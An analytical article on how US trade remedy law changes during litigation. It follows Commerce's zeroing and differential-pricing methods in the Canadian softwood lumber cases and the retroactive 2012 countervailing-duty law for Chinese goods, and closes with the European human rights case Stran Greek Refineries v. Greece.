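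The separate 10% tariff on lumber is based on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The US government argues that lumber imports have contributed to mill closures and weakened demand for American wood. Including this tariff, the total US tax on Canadian softwood lumber is almost 35%, down from 45%, according to a British Columbia industry group quoted in Depner (2026), *U.S. sets tax total for Canadian softwood lumber exports*.

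Binational panels cannot review the section 232 tariff. On $100 of lumber at the new combined rate, an importer owes $24.75 in duties and $10 in tariff. After a complete victory before the panels, the importer could eventually recover the $24.75, with interest, but not the $10. If the president responded by raising the tariff to 35%, the importer would owe as much on the next shipment as before.

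## Zeroing: replacing a condemned calculation method

Most Canadian lumber producers now face a 24.75% duty, of which 10.64 percentage points are for dumping, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Softwood lumber*. Dumping rates depend heavily on how Commerce calculates them, and Commerce can change its methods without a vote in Congress. Since 2004, the WTO, US courts and binational panels have all found fault with those methods. Commerce has replaced several of them, but it still uses zeroing, the practice the WTO objected to first.

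### How Commerce can change a method

US law requires Commerce to compare an exporter's home prices with its US prices but leaves many details open. For example, it allows a special comparison when US prices "differ significantly" among customers, regions or periods, but it doesn't define "significantly", so Commerce has to choose a test. If a court or panel rejects that test, the case goes back to Commerce, which can choose another one that fits the same words.

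Adopting a new method also takes Commerce fewer formal steps than writing a regulation. A NAFTA panel noted in *Certain Softwood Lumber Products From Canada* (2023) that the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears trade appeals, treats the test for price differences as an interpretation of the statute. Commerce therefore did not have to publish a proposal and take comments before using the test. Because panels apply administrative practice as well as statutes, a new method can become part of the law they apply.

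### Four sales and two dumping margins

Zeroing means counting any sale above the home price as a difference of zero, so that it cannot offset sales below the home price. Suppose a company charges an average of $100 at home and makes four US sales:

| US price | Home price minus US price | The same with zeroing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $90 | $10 | $10 |
| $95 | $5 | $5 |
| $105 | −$5 | $0 |
| $110 | −$10 | $0 |
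| Total: $400 | $0 | $15 |

Commerce divides the total difference by the value of the US sales. The dumping margin is 0% without zeroing and 3.75% ($15 divided by $400) with it. Commerce ignores margins below 2% in a new investigation, so in this case the company pays a duty only if Commerce uses zeroing.

The argument for zeroing is that a US producer that loses a customer to the $90 sale gains nothing from the $110 sale. Without zeroing, an exporter could undercut US producers in one region and hide it by charging more elsewhere. The argument against zeroing is that a company whose prices vary can owe a duty even though it charges as much in the United States, on average, as it does at home.

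### The WTO rulings

The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, reasoned that dumping concerns an exporter's product as a whole, so an agency may not disregard the sales that show no dumping. It applied this to one US practice after another:

| Ruling adopted | Case and complainant | Use of zeroing that it rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2004 | DS264, Canada | Comparing average prices in the 2002 lumber investigation |
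| May 2006 | DS294, European Communities | Comparing average prices in investigations generally, and zeroing in certain annual reviews |
| January 2007 | DS322, Japan | Comparing individual sales in investigations, and zeroing in annual reviews generally |
| May 2008 | DS344, Mexico | Annual reviews, again |
| February 2009 | DS350, European Communities | Continued zeroing under existing duty orders |
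| September 2016 | DS464, South Korea | Zeroing in cases of targeted dumping |

The United States put the lumber ruling into effect from April 27, 2005, but Commerce kept zeroing. It recalculated the dumping margins by comparing individual home sales with individual US sales, and zeroed those differences instead. The Appellate Body rejected that version too in 2006.

A NAFTA panel reviewing the same duties had twice accepted zeroing, but in June 2005 it changed its mind and told Commerce to recalculate the margins back to 2002 without zeroing. The panel relied on an old rule that US courts should not read a statute in a way that violates international law if another reading is possible. It also said it might have decided differently if the trade representative had chosen not to carry out the WTO ruling, so the US decision to comply had given the exporters an argument under US law.

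Commerce gave up zeroing more generally in two steps. In December 2006 it announced that it would stop zeroing when it compared average prices in new investigations. In February 2012 it adopted the same kind of comparison, also without zeroing, as its normal method in annual reviews. Neither change needed a new statute. But Commerce kept zeroing for cases in which it suspected targeted dumping, and it soon adopted a new test to identify those cases.

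### Differential pricing

Congress had created an exception for targeted dumping in 1994 that lets Commerce compare the average home price with the price of each US sale. Commerce may use it only if there is a pattern of US prices that differ significantly among customers, regions or periods, and if it explains why one of its ordinary methods cannot account for the differences. When Commerce uses this exception, it zeroes the sales above the home price.

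In 2013 Commerce began to apply the exception through a method called differential pricing. The Federal Circuit's *Stupp Corporation v. United States* (2021) describes the steps:

1. For each product, Commerce compares the prices in one group, such as sales to one customer or in one region or period, with the prices of all other sales in that category. If a statistic called Cohen's d is at least 0.8, the sales in the group "pass".
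2. Commerce works out what share of the exporter's US sales passed. At 33% or less, it uses the ordinary method without zeroing. At 66% or more, it considers the exception for all sales. In between, it considers the exception only for the sales that passed.
3. Commerce calculates the dumping margin both ways. It uses the exception if this lifts the margin above the level it ignores, or raises a margin already above that level by at least 25%.

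Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average prices, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the prices are within each group. Suppose one customer pays $99 and $101 for two loads of lumber, and a second customer pays $102 and $104. The averages are $100 and $103. Each price is $1 from its group's average, so the standard deviation is $1. Cohen's d is therefore $3 divided by $1, or 3, and the sales pass easily.

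If the first customer had paid $95 and $105 and the second $98 and $108, the averages would still be $100 and $103, but the standard deviation would be $5. Cohen's d would be only 0.6, and the sales would fail the test. The idea is that a $3 gap is less remarkable when prices vary a lot anyway.

In the first example, the second customer's higher prices also pass the test, because it does not distinguish higher prices from lower ones. Canada objected that unusually high and low prices to various customers, regions and periods did not form a pattern. Commerce answered that high prices can hide dumping as well.

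Resolute, a Canadian lumber company, also argued that Commerce had turned the exception into the rule. It counted 165 investigations and reviews from a single year, and in 145 of them at least one company had a third or more of its sales pass. Commerce did not dispute the count but told a US court that it used the alternative calculation for a "relatively small number" of companies, because the third step screens out many cases.

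### A WTO panel accepts zeroing, and the appeal goes nowhere

Canada challenged the US use of differential pricing on lumber at the WTO in case DS534. In April 2019 the panel departed from the Appellate Body's earlier rulings and accepted zeroing under the targeted-dumping exception. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) emphasized the panel's reasoning that the exception would be useless if zeroing were forbidden.

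The four sales above show why. They average $100, the same as the home price, so comparing averages gives a margin of 0%. Comparing each sale with the home price also gives 0% unless Commerce zeroes the sales at $105 and $110. In simple cases like this one, the exception changes the result only if Commerce uses zeroing. This seems to be the best argument for zeroing, though it applies only where an exporter really has targeted someone.

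The same panel found that differential pricing violated WTO rules for other reasons, so Canada had won part of its case. Canada appealed the panel's finding on zeroing that June. But the United States had been blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, partly because of its rulings on zeroing, and in December 2019 the body was left with too few members to hear appeals.

The WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so neither half of the DS534 decision took legal effect. The United States then appealed a 2020 panel decision against its lumber subsidy findings, and that case has also stalled, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Appeals, Challenges and Decisions*. A government that loses before a WTO panel can now generally avoid a binding ruling by appealing, so exporters have had to rely more on US law.

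### What the US appeals court rejected

In *Stupp*, the Korean pipe maker SeAH Steel challenged a dumping margin of 2.53%, just above the 2% threshold below which Commerce disregards margins. SeAH had run differential pricing on ten made-up sets of sales based on its own data, and the method found a pattern in five of them. Commerce refused to consider this evidence because SeAH submitted it too late, and the Federal Circuit upheld that refusal. The court also upheld the second and third steps of differential pricing but doubted the first.

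Jacob Cohen, the statistician who developed the test, assumed that each group's values follow a bell curve, with the same spread and the same number of values. A Cohen's d of 0.8 then means that about 47% of the combined area under the two curves does not overlap, but it has no such fixed meaning for other data. Commerce was applying the test to groups with as few as two sales. If those sales had almost identical prices, the spread was tiny and even a trivial price difference could pass the test. The judges asked Commerce to explain why it could ignore Cohen's assumptions.

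Another case, *Mid Continent*, concerned how Commerce combined the spread of two groups of sales. Commerce weighted the groups equally, even if one had two sales and the other had thousands. The statistical literature uses a weighted average for groups of different sizes. The Federal Circuit sent the question back to Commerce in 2019 and again in 2022.

Commerce kept the test, arguing that the assumptions matter only for estimates from a sample, while it had data on every sale. It also said Cohen's d only helped it choose between methods and was not part of the dumping margin calculation itself.

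The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments in *Marmen Inc. v. United States* (2025), a case about Canadian wind towers. Cohen's assumptions were about whole populations, not only samples. Having every price lets Commerce calculate the same number each time, but doesn't make that number a good measure of the difference between two groups. The choice of method matters because a mistake in the first step can lead Commerce to use the wrong calculation for the duty.

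The judges were surely right about the second defense, because the choice between methods can determine whether an exporter owes anything. But they did not reject zeroing, which the court had repeatedly allowed despite the WTO rulings. They told Commerce not to use Cohen's d on data like Marmen's and let it develop another analysis if it could justify it. A day later, the Federal Circuit gave Commerce the same instruction for SeAH's pipes in *Stupp Corporation v. US* (2025).

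### What the binational panels did with these rulings

Canada requested a panel on the original lumber dumping duties in December 2017. The parties filed their briefs in 2018, but the governments did not form the panel until 2022. By then the appeals court had decided *Stupp*, and the 2023 lumber panel let the exporters rely on it even though they had not raised its statistical points with Commerce. A moving reference can therefore help exporters as well as governments if the courts change their reading of the law while a case is pending.

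The panel refused to follow its 2005 predecessor on zeroing. This time the trade representative was not proposing any change in response to the WTO, and appeals court precedents left the decision whether to make one to the executive branch. The panel told Commerce only to explain its use of Cohen's d and its choice of average. The case ended on November 6, 2026, almost nine years after Canada's request, when the panel approved Commerce's second revised decision.

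A different panel reviewed the dumping duties for 2017–2018. Its July 21, 2025 decision was the first on lumber after *Marmen*. According to FEA's *USMCA Panel Rules on First Administrative Review Antidumping Challenge* (2025), the panel sent back the use of Cohen's d and the simple averages, and told Commerce to follow the recent court rulings. But it upheld zeroing and the third step of differential pricing. Commerce had until October 20 to respond.

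It never had to, because Canada withdrew all its claims on September 5 and the panel dismissed the case on September 17. Canada dropped its challenge to the next year's dumping duties at the same time. Its reason is unclear, but the dumping rates for 2017–2018 ranged from only 1.15% to 1.99%, so the exporters may have had little to gain, and they had no guarantee that a new test would give a lower rate.

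### The price difference test

Commerce replaced Cohen's d with the price difference test, which compares the average price of a product to one customer, in one region or in one quarter with the average for all other customers, regions or quarters. If the two averages differ by more than 2% in either direction, the sales in that group pass the test.

Commerce kept the 33% threshold from the old second step but dropped the mixed approach. If more than 33% of an exporter's sales pass, Commerce now considers the exception for all of the exporter's sales. Previously, if half of an exporter's sales passed, Commerce would have applied zeroing only to that half. The third step is unchanged.

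In the earlier example with averages of $100 and $103, the sales now pass whether the individual prices are $1 or $5 from the average. The new test avoids the bad statistics by leaving out the spread of prices. It is much easier to understand, but it cannot distinguish an unusual price from the normal swings of a volatile market.

The test reached Canadian lumber in a case about imports from 2021, which the Canadian parties had taken to a US court instead of a panel. In the Court of International Trade's *Government of Canada v. United States* (2026), decided on July 27, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves approved Commerce's new calculation. Nearly all the sales had passed, and the rates had hardly moved:

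| Company | Share of sales that passed the new test | Dumping rate with Cohen's d | Dumping rate with the new test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canfor | 99.40% | 5.25% | 5.25% |
| West Fraser | 99.82% | 6.96% | 7.06% |
| Companies not examined individually | – | 6.20% | 6.26% |

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 ended the rule that courts should defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The exporters argued that the judge therefore had to find the best reading of "differ significantly". Choe-Groves answered that the appeals court still asks only whether Commerce's statistical tests and cutoffs are reasonable, as it had in *Marmen*. That is a fair account of the precedent, but whether a 2% difference is "significant" seems to be at least partly a question of what the statute means, so the exporters' point deserved a fuller answer.

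They also cited the official statement on the 1994 law, in which the administration told Commerce to judge patterns case by case because a small difference may matter in one industry and not in another. In 2008 Commerce itself had rejected a 2% test in a case about steel nails because a fixed cutoff did not account for price variations in that market. Commerce replied that its new test does adapt, because it compares each exporter's prices with that exporter's other prices. Commerce added that the older test had covered only lower prices.

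This reply is weak because the 2% cutoff stays the same for lumber, nails and wind towers, even though the prices being compared change from case to case. Commerce's better argument was that it already uses 2% elsewhere. Commerce ignores dumping margins below 2% in new investigations, and it judges sales to affiliated companies by the 98% to 102% band that it adopted after losing an earlier WTO case.

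The exporters' last main argument was that lumber prices are volatile, so price differences between quarters are weak evidence of targeting. Resolute had made a similar point about 2015–2016, when lumber prices rose by nearly 20% in a year. Commerce replied that, under a 2015 appeals court decision, it did not have to find out why prices differ, and Choe-Groves accepted this.

The U.S. Court of International Trade had already approved the new test in May, in a case brought by the Japanese steelmaker Toyo Kohan. But its rulings do not bind binational panels, and the Federal Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the price difference test yet.

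### Did the exporters win anything?

Commerce can fairly say that it answered each objection. It eventually stopped using zeroing in ordinary comparisons after the WTO rejected it there, and it dropped Cohen's d after the appeals court rejected that measure. The court had expressly allowed a new analysis and had already approved the steps that Commerce kept. No US appeals court had told Commerce to give up zeroing or lower the duties.

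The exporters can point out that Canfor's rate did not change and West Fraser's went up. The ordinary method gave both companies margins so low that Commerce would have treated them as zero, so their entire dumping duty depended on the exception. A test that 99% of sales pass seems unable to identify an unusual pattern of prices. Choe-Groves counted the high pass rates as support for Commerce's conclusion, but they could just as well show that the 2% band is too narrow for lumber.

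Commerce complied with *Marmen*, because that ruling covered only the statistical test. But the exporters have a good case that the new test is no better at finding targeted dumping, and in one respect it is worse, since Cohen's d was at least meant to allow for normal price variation. The result now depends almost entirely on the third step, which mainly measures how much difference zeroing makes.

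### Do the treaty's amendment rules cover a change of method?

Article 10.10 covers only amendments to statutes, and Congress has not changed the words "differ significantly" since 1994. Commerce could therefore introduce differential pricing and the price difference test without consulting Canada, and Canada could not ask a panel for an opinion under the procedure for reviewing amendments. Canada could argue that a new method has the same effect as a new statute, but the treaty lists "administrative practice" separately from statutes when it describes the law that panels apply, so it is hard to read "statutes" as including administrative practice.

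US law limits some changes of method, though not for the benefit of foreign exporters. The trade representative must consult Congress before an agency changes a regulation or a written general policy in response to a WTO ruling. The 2005 lumber panel found that this requirement did not apply to zeroing, because Commerce had no written policy on it.

Exporters have more room to challenge a change of method by Commerce than an amendment by Congress. A US court or binational panel can review whether Commerce's choice is reasonable and fits the statute, but a panel reviewing a duty decision has to apply the amendment. If Congress had written Cohen's d and the 0.8 cutoff into the law, the judges in *Marmen* could not have rejected them for bad statistics. However, Commerce can replace a rejected method during the remand, and exporters then have to challenge the new one. In the case about 2021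 lumber, Commerce replaced the method and the court approved the replacement, both within about 15 months of *Marmen*.

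## Duties on Chinese goods, 2011 to 2014: a law made retroactive during an appeal

In December 2011 a US appeals court ruled that Commerce could not impose countervailing duties on Chinese goods. Twelve weeks later, Congress gave Commerce that power and backdated it by more than five years. The new law applied even to the case that had prompted it, because that case was still on appeal, whereas the 1994 amendments passed in response to the lumber panel had applied only to later cases.

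### Subsidies in a non-market economy

In US trade law, a non-market economy is a country whose prices and costs do not follow market principles closely enough for Commerce to rely on them. For years Commerce imposed antidumping duties, but not countervailing duties, on goods from such countries. According to the U.S. Court of International Trade, Commerce thought it could not identify and measure the effects of subsidies in a centralized economy. If the state sets the price of steel, loans and electricity, there is no market price from which to measure a discount. The appeals court accepted Commerce's policy in 1986 in *Georgetown Steel*, which the 1993 lumber panel relied on.

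In November 2006 Commerce opened an investigation of Chinese coated paper and announced that it would reconsider whether it could find and measure subsidies in China. The following March it concluded that it could, because China's economy had moved far enough from the Soviet model. But it still classed China as a non-market economy when it calculated antidumping duties, so it ignored prices in China and estimated what the goods would have cost to make in a market economy.

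Using both duties together can charge an exporter twice for one subsidy. Suppose a factory would sell a steel rack for $100 without any subsidy. Cheap state steel saves it $10, which it takes off its price everywhere, and it cuts its US price by a further $10:

| | Market economy | Non-market economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home price that Commerce uses | $90 (actual) | $100 (estimated from unsubsidized costs) |
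| US price | $80 | $80 |
| Antidumping duty | $10 | $20 |
| Countervailing duty | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $20 | $30 |

The extra $10 is the steel subsidy counted a second time. If the factory had kept the saving as profit, its US price would have been $90 and nothing would have been counted twice. The amount counted twice therefore depends on how far a subsidy lowered the export price, which is hard to measure.

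### The tire ruling

In 2008 Commerce imposed both antidumping and countervailing duties on Chinese off-road tires. GPX, a tire importer, and Chinese manufacturers sued that September. The trade court found the likely double counting unreasonable, and in 2010 it told Commerce to drop the countervailing duties because Commerce could not work out how much double counting there was.

The appeals court affirmed on December 19, 2011, but for a much broader reason, which Justia's *GPX Int'l Tire Corp. v. United States* (2011) summarizes. When Congress re-enacted the duty law in 1988 and 1994, Commerce and the courts already held that government payments in non-market economies were not subsidies. The court held that Congress had adopted this view by re-enacting the law, so Commerce could not abandon it without a new statute, however well it measured the subsidies.

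The ruling was debatable. The statute covers subsidies from "the government of a country" and makes no exception for non-market economies, and the judges did not think its meaning was clear from the text alone. Congress had also given Commerce money for a group that handled countervailing duties on Chinese goods, which suggests it did not believe such duties were illegal.

### What Congress passed

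The administration asked Congress for a new law and, on March 5, 2012, asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Trade Remedy Laws and Nonmarket Economies* (2012). The House passed a bill on March 6 and the Senate passed it on March 7, without committee reports. President Obama signed it on March 13.

*Public Law 112–99* (U.S. Congress, 2012) has two operative sections with different starting dates. Section 1 applies countervailing duties to imports from non-market economies, unless Commerce cannot identify and measure the subsidies because the economy is essentially a single entity. It covers every proceeding begun on or after November 20, 2006, the resulting customs actions, and any related federal court case.

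Section 2 addresses double counting by requiring Commerce to reduce the antidumping duty by the amount a subsidy has inflated the dumping margin, if Commerce can reasonably estimate that amount. Congress added this requirement because the WTO's Appellate Body had ruled against US double counting in March 2011. But the section covers only investigations and reviews begun on or after March 13, 2012, and decisions that Commerce redoes under section 129, the procedure for responding to WTO rulings. Tire importers were therefore subject to the backdated duty but not protected by section 2.

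According to an article on vLex, the court's ruling would have invalidated more than two dozen countervailing duty orders and investigations. The law preserved all of those that met its November 2006 cutoff. That date matches the start of the coated paper case, so the law covered Commerce's new policy from the beginning.

### Why the tire case was still open

An appeals court's decision becomes final only when the court issues its mandate, the formal order that returns the case to the lower court. The court had not issued the mandate when Congress acted, because the request for a rehearing was still pending.

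The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit granted the rehearing on May 9. In *GPX International Tire Corp. v. U.S.* (2012), the judges accepted that Congress had clearly meant to overrule them and that they had to apply the new law. It made no difference that members of Congress had discussed the case by name.

The judges also used the new law to reject the argument that had won for the exporters in the trade court. They reasoned that Congress would not have added a rule against double counting if the old statute already contained one, so the old statute must have allowed it. They thus treated a provision that Congress wrote to protect exporters from double counting as evidence against those who had already sued over it. The inference follows an ordinary rule of interpretation, but it is a little harsh, since the trade court had objected to an unreasonable method and had not claimed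 to find an express ban.

The exporters still had one constitutional argument, that the two starting dates created a special, worse rule for a handful of cases. The judges did not want to decide it without fuller briefing, so they sent it back to the trade court and issued their mandate on May 16.

### Where US law draws the line

The judges relied on *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision. A 1991 ruling had shortened the time limit for securities fraud suits, and a court dismissed the Plaut investors' suit as too late. The investors did not appeal. Congress then passed a law telling courts to reinstate suits dismissed for that reason, and the Supreme Court struck it down.

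Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution gives federal courts the power to decide cases conclusively, subject to review only by higher courts. While an appeal is possible, the courts have not finished deciding the case, and the last court to hear it must apply the law in force when it rules. Once the appeals are over, a statute that reverses the result would let Congress act as one more court of appeal.

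Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that Congress had often let courts reopen final judgments. This law covered a whole class of investors, many of whom had reasonably thought they had sued in time, and it left the courts to decide who should win. The two justices considered the majority's rule arbitrary because it let Congress help an investor who had appealed but not one with an identical claim who had accepted defeat.

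In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), victims of terrorism with unpaid judgments against Iran sought to collect about $1.75 billion in assets linked to its central bank. While the case was pending, Congress passed a statute that made those assets available and identified the lawsuit by its docket number. The Supreme Court upheld the statute by six votes to two. Ginsburg, now writing for the majority, said that Congress may change the law for a pending case even if the change all but settles the outcome, because the judge still applies a new legal rule to the facts. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented on the ground that Congress had left the judge almost nothing to decide and had in effect chosen the winner itself.

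The tire law was easier to defend than the one in *Bank Markazi* because it covered dozens of proceedings and all future ones. Roberts was more persuasive about what Congress was doing in *Bank Markazi*, but his approach would require judges to decide how specific a law may be. *Plaut* is easier to apply because a company can usually tell whether its case is over, but it gives the company little protection before then. European human rights law can restrain a government that changes the law to win a pending case, as a Greek arbitration dispute shows.

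### Retroactive, but not a punishment

Guangdong Wireking, a Chinese maker of kitchen shelving and racks, brought the next constitutional challenge to reach the appeals court. Commerce had set Wireking's antidumping rate at 95.99% and its countervailing rate at 13.30%, of which 11.76 percentage points offset the benefit of cheap steel wire rod. Wireking argued that backdating the duties without an adjustment for double counting punished it for past conduct, in violation of the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws.

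The government replied that the new law was not retroactive. It argued that Commerce had always had the power to charge these duties, that the December 2011 ruling was a mistake, and that Congress had merely said so. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this argument in *Guangdong Wireking Housewares v. US* (2014). Congress may change a law for pending cases, but it may not tell judges what the old version meant. Otherwise, the court pointed out, Congress could keep any amendment from counting as retroactive by declaring that the courts had misread the original. In 1994 the administration had similarly defended its lumber amendments as clarifications.

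Wireking still lost, because the ban normally covers criminal penalties. The judges could find only three civil laws that the Supreme Court had struck down under it, none of them since 1878. They treated duties as a remedy for harm to US producers and any double counting as a small "imprecision". Wireking had not proved that double counting occurred in its case. It had also conceded that the law would have been constitutional if it had given no one an adjustment, which weakened its complaint about the gap between the two dates.

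Judge Kathleen O'Malley agreed with the result but thought the law might not be retroactive. The December 2011 decision had never become final, so in her view it had never settled what the old statute meant.

GPX lost its own last appeal a year later, in *GPX International Tire Corp. v. US* (2015). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that Congress needed only a rational reason to make the law retroactive, and that correcting an unexpected ruling was one. The Supreme Court had accepted retroactive periods of six and seven years in other cases, so the court did not consider five years too long. GPX's earliest affected imports arrived in December 2007, after Commerce had announced its new policy and opened the tire investigation.

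The argument about notice is partly right, because GPX knew it might have to pay. But it knew only that Commerce claimed the power to charge the duties. An importer that read the statute as the appeals court later did, and won on that reading, ended up no better off than one that had misread it.

### China's case at the WTO

China asked for consultations in September 2012 and brought case DS449. It attacked the backdating under Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which requires governments to publish their trade rules and provide independent review of customs decisions. It had three main claims about the law:

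- The United States had not published the law promptly, since the law took effect from 2006 but appeared only in 2012.
- The United States had enforced a higher duty or a new burden on imports before officially publishing it.
- Congress had interfered with the duty of customs agencies to follow the decisions of the courts that review them.

The panel rejected all three claims in March 2014. On the third, it held that an agency's duty to obey the courts does not stop a legislature from changing the law. China did not appeal that finding, although the third claim was the closest to the exporters' real grievance.

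The panel found that the United States had enforced section 1 before publishing it, but a majority found that the law had not increased duties. The majority compared the law with Commerce's actual practice since 2006, which was already to charge countervailing duties on Chinese goods.

The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2014), issued in July, reversed this reasoning. It held that traders are entitled to rely on published law, and that an agency's unlawful practice cannot replace it. The panel should have determined what the earlier statute meant from its text, court rulings and expert opinion, as well as Commerce's practice. This seems right, because under the panel's approach a government could break its own law for several years, legalize the practice retroactively and then show that duties had not risen.

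The Appellate Body then tried to answer the question itself. Commerce's record was inconsistent. Its 1998 regulations and a 2002 decision on a Hungarian chemical suggested it thought it could not charge these duties, but its decisions after 2006 suggested the opposite. The panel had barely examined the period before 2006. The legal experts for China and the United States, both American professors, disagreed about how much weight the December 2011 ruling carried. *Wireking* addressed that point but came too late for the panel's record. The Appellate Body could not finish the analysis, and WTO rules did not let it send the case back to the panel.

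Congress had stopped the December 2011 ruling from becoming final, and this then weakened the ruling as evidence that Congress had changed the law.

### What each side got

The United States avoided any finding against the law. USTR's *China Fails Second Time in its Challenge to US Countervailing Duty Law* (2014) presented the result as a second victory. That overstates it, because the Appellate Body had rejected the reasoning behind the first victory and had not approved the law.

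Two weeks later, in a statement to WTO members, USTR's *United States* (2014) acknowledged that there were no findings either way. It also listed as an "uncontested" fact that no court had ruled against Commerce before Congress acted. That is hard to reconcile with the trade court's 2010 order to drop the tire duties and the appeals court's decision affirming it, unless rulings still open to appeal do not count.

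China won its separate claim about double counting. The panel found that the United States had broken WTO subsidy rules in 25 proceedings begun between November 2006 and March 2012, because Commerce had not investigated whether it was charging twice. The United States did not contest the substance of that finding on appeal, and the Appellate Body rejected its procedural objection. WTO rules therefore gave exporters an argument that US courts had refused to accept. But changes under section 129 generally affect only later imports, so the finding did little for companies that wanted their old deposits back.

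### Why slow cases are more exposed

If GPX had won a final judgment and collected its refund before March 2012, *Plaut* would have protected that result, though Congress could still have imposed the duties on GPX's next shipment. GPX could not make its victory final by itself, because the government could ask for a rehearing and then for Supreme Court review. Congress needed only 12 weeks to amend the law, so even a much faster lawsuit might still have been open when the amendment passed.

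Delay has more effect on how many other cases an amendment can reach. Wireking had sued in October 2009, and the trade court put its case on hold until the tire case ended. Waiting for a test case saves everyone the cost of arguing the same point, but it also left Wireking with no judgment to protect when the law changed.

Open customs accounts can have the same effect. In the *Tembec* lumber case, the court could order refunds on older imports because the accounts had stayed open during years of appeals. GPX's deposits were also still unsettled, so Congress could still change the law that applied to them. GPX argued that customs would have closed its accounts automatically in September 2009 if it had not sued, but the Federal Circuit did not consider the delay significant.

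Exporters are exposed to retroactive changes in the law for even longer in binational panel reviews, some of which now take six years or more. *Plaut* may not protect a final panel decision, because that ruling rests on the constitutional powers of federal courts. Canadian exporters would probably have to rely on the USMCA's promise that panel decisions are binding and on its limits on amending duty statutes, but a US court might not enforce either against a later act of Congress.

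## Stran Greek Refineries v. Greece: a law that cancelled an arbitral award

In 1987 the Greek parliament cancelled an arbitral award against the Greek state, which the state was still contesting in court. The company that had won the award took Greece to the European Court of Human Rights. That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty that Greece had ratified and could not amend alone. Unlike a binational panel reviewing a duty, the court's judges could ask whether the Greek parliament was entitled to pass the law.

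### A refinery that nobody built

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Stran Greek Refineries and Stratis Andreadis v. Greece* (1994) traces the dispute to July 1972, when a military junta ruled Greece. Stratis Andreadis, a leading businessman, signed a contract with the government to build a $76 million oil refinery at Megara, near Athens, through his company Stran. The state promised to buy the land by the end of the year. In November 1973, ministers announced they would give the land back to its owners, and the police ordered work to stop.

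After democracy returned in 1974, a new law let the government revise or end contracts that the junta had made with investors on favorable terms. The constitution required parliament to pass this law "once and for all" within three months. The government invited Andreadis to renegotiate, got no reply, and terminated the contract in October 1977. Stran did not challenge the termination, but in 1978 it sued for its expenses, arguing that the state had broken the contract while it was still in force.

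The contract left disputes to arbitrators, whose award was to be final. The state therefore argued in the Athens court that Stran's claim belonged in arbitration, and when the court disagreed, the state started an arbitration itself. Stran objected that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction, but in February 1984 they ruled that they had it. They found the state 70% responsible for Stran's losses and Stran 30%, partly because Stran had begun work without planning permission. They accepted Stran's claims up to 116.3 million drachmas, $16.1 million and 614,627 French francs.

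The state then reversed its position and asked the Athens courts to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrators had lacked jurisdiction. Two courts refused, in 1985 and 1986, holding that the arbitration clause still covered disputes that had arisen before the contract ended. The state appealed to the Court of Cassation, Greece's highest civil court.

### What Law 1701/1987 did

The Court of Cassation planned to hear the appeal on May 4, 1987. According to Stran's lawyer, whom the government did not contradict, the judge who prepared the case had already recommended dismissing the appeal. The state had the hearing postponed to June 1 on the ground that a bill about the case was before parliament. Parliament passed Law 1701/1987 on May 22, and the law took effect three days later.

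Most of the law concerned a different company's oil and gas concession in the Sea of Thrace. Article 12 stated the "true and lawful meaning" of the 1975 law on junta contracts. It did not name Stran, but Stran's was the only dispute of this kind then before the courts.

| Paragraph of Article 12 | What it did | Court of Cassation's view in 1989 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ended the arbitration clause in every contract terminated under the 1975 law | Constitutional |
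| 2 | Cancelled awards made under those clauses | Constitutional |
| 3 | Barred all claims against the state under those contracts as too late | Not decided |
| 4 | Voided pending court cases over those claims | Unconstitutional |

The division of the court that heard the appeal first refused to apply Article 12. It reasoned that if parliament could pass only one law on these contracts, it could not rewrite that law 12 years later and call the result an interpretation. The full court disagreed in March 1989. It thought the 1975 law was unclear and noted that countries differed on whether an arbitration clause survives the end of a contract. The full court objected to the fourth paragraph of Article 12, but the first two were enough to defeat Stran. In April 1990 the division declared the award void.

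### Why the court found the trial unfair

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing in disputes over civil rights. Greece argued that its constitution let parliament interpret its own laws, and that an interpretation applies to pending cases because it does not change the law. The US government later defended its backdated duties on Chinese goods with a similar argument. Greece added that Stran had been free to argue its case before the Court of Cassation, which could have rejected Article 12 as unconstitutional.

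The Strasbourg judges ruled unanimously for Stran in December 1994. They focused on when and how parliament had acted. The state had opted for arbitration and lost, had twice failed to have the award annulled, and had then changed the law days before the final hearing. Although Stran had been able to present its arguments, the division had nothing meaningful left to decide once the full Court of Cassation had upheld the first two paragraphs.

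Greece fairly pointed out that Stran had also changed its position on arbitration and that Greek judges and scholars disagreed about the clause. But the Court of Cassation was about to settle that disagreement, so the state needed parliament to step in only if it wanted to be sure of the answer.

### Why the award counted as property

The Convention's first protocol protects "possessions". Greece said that Stran had none, because the Court of Cassation could still have annulled the award. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the debt was well enough established to be enforceable. A 1979 Athens decision, which had let Stran's original lawsuit proceed, gave Stran only a hope of payment. But the award was final under both the contract and Greek law. Judges could annul it only on a short list of grounds that did not include the merits, and two courts had already found that none applied.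 Stran therefore had a right to the money before the last appeal was over.

Greece's remaining defense was that the 1975 and 1987 laws served the public interest by helping to rid public life of the dictatorship's legacy. The government argued that the contract had harmed the economy and made the junta appear to have the support of leading businessmen. The refinery plan had also set off one of the largest demonstrations against the regime.

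The judges did not question that aim, and they accepted that a democratic government could end a contract it considered harmful. But the state must then pay compensation, and it may not use the termination to remove the tribunal that decides how much it owes. International courts and arbitrators had held this since the 1930s. The judges also thought it would be unjust to treat every agreement with a dictatorship as void once the dictatorship fell.

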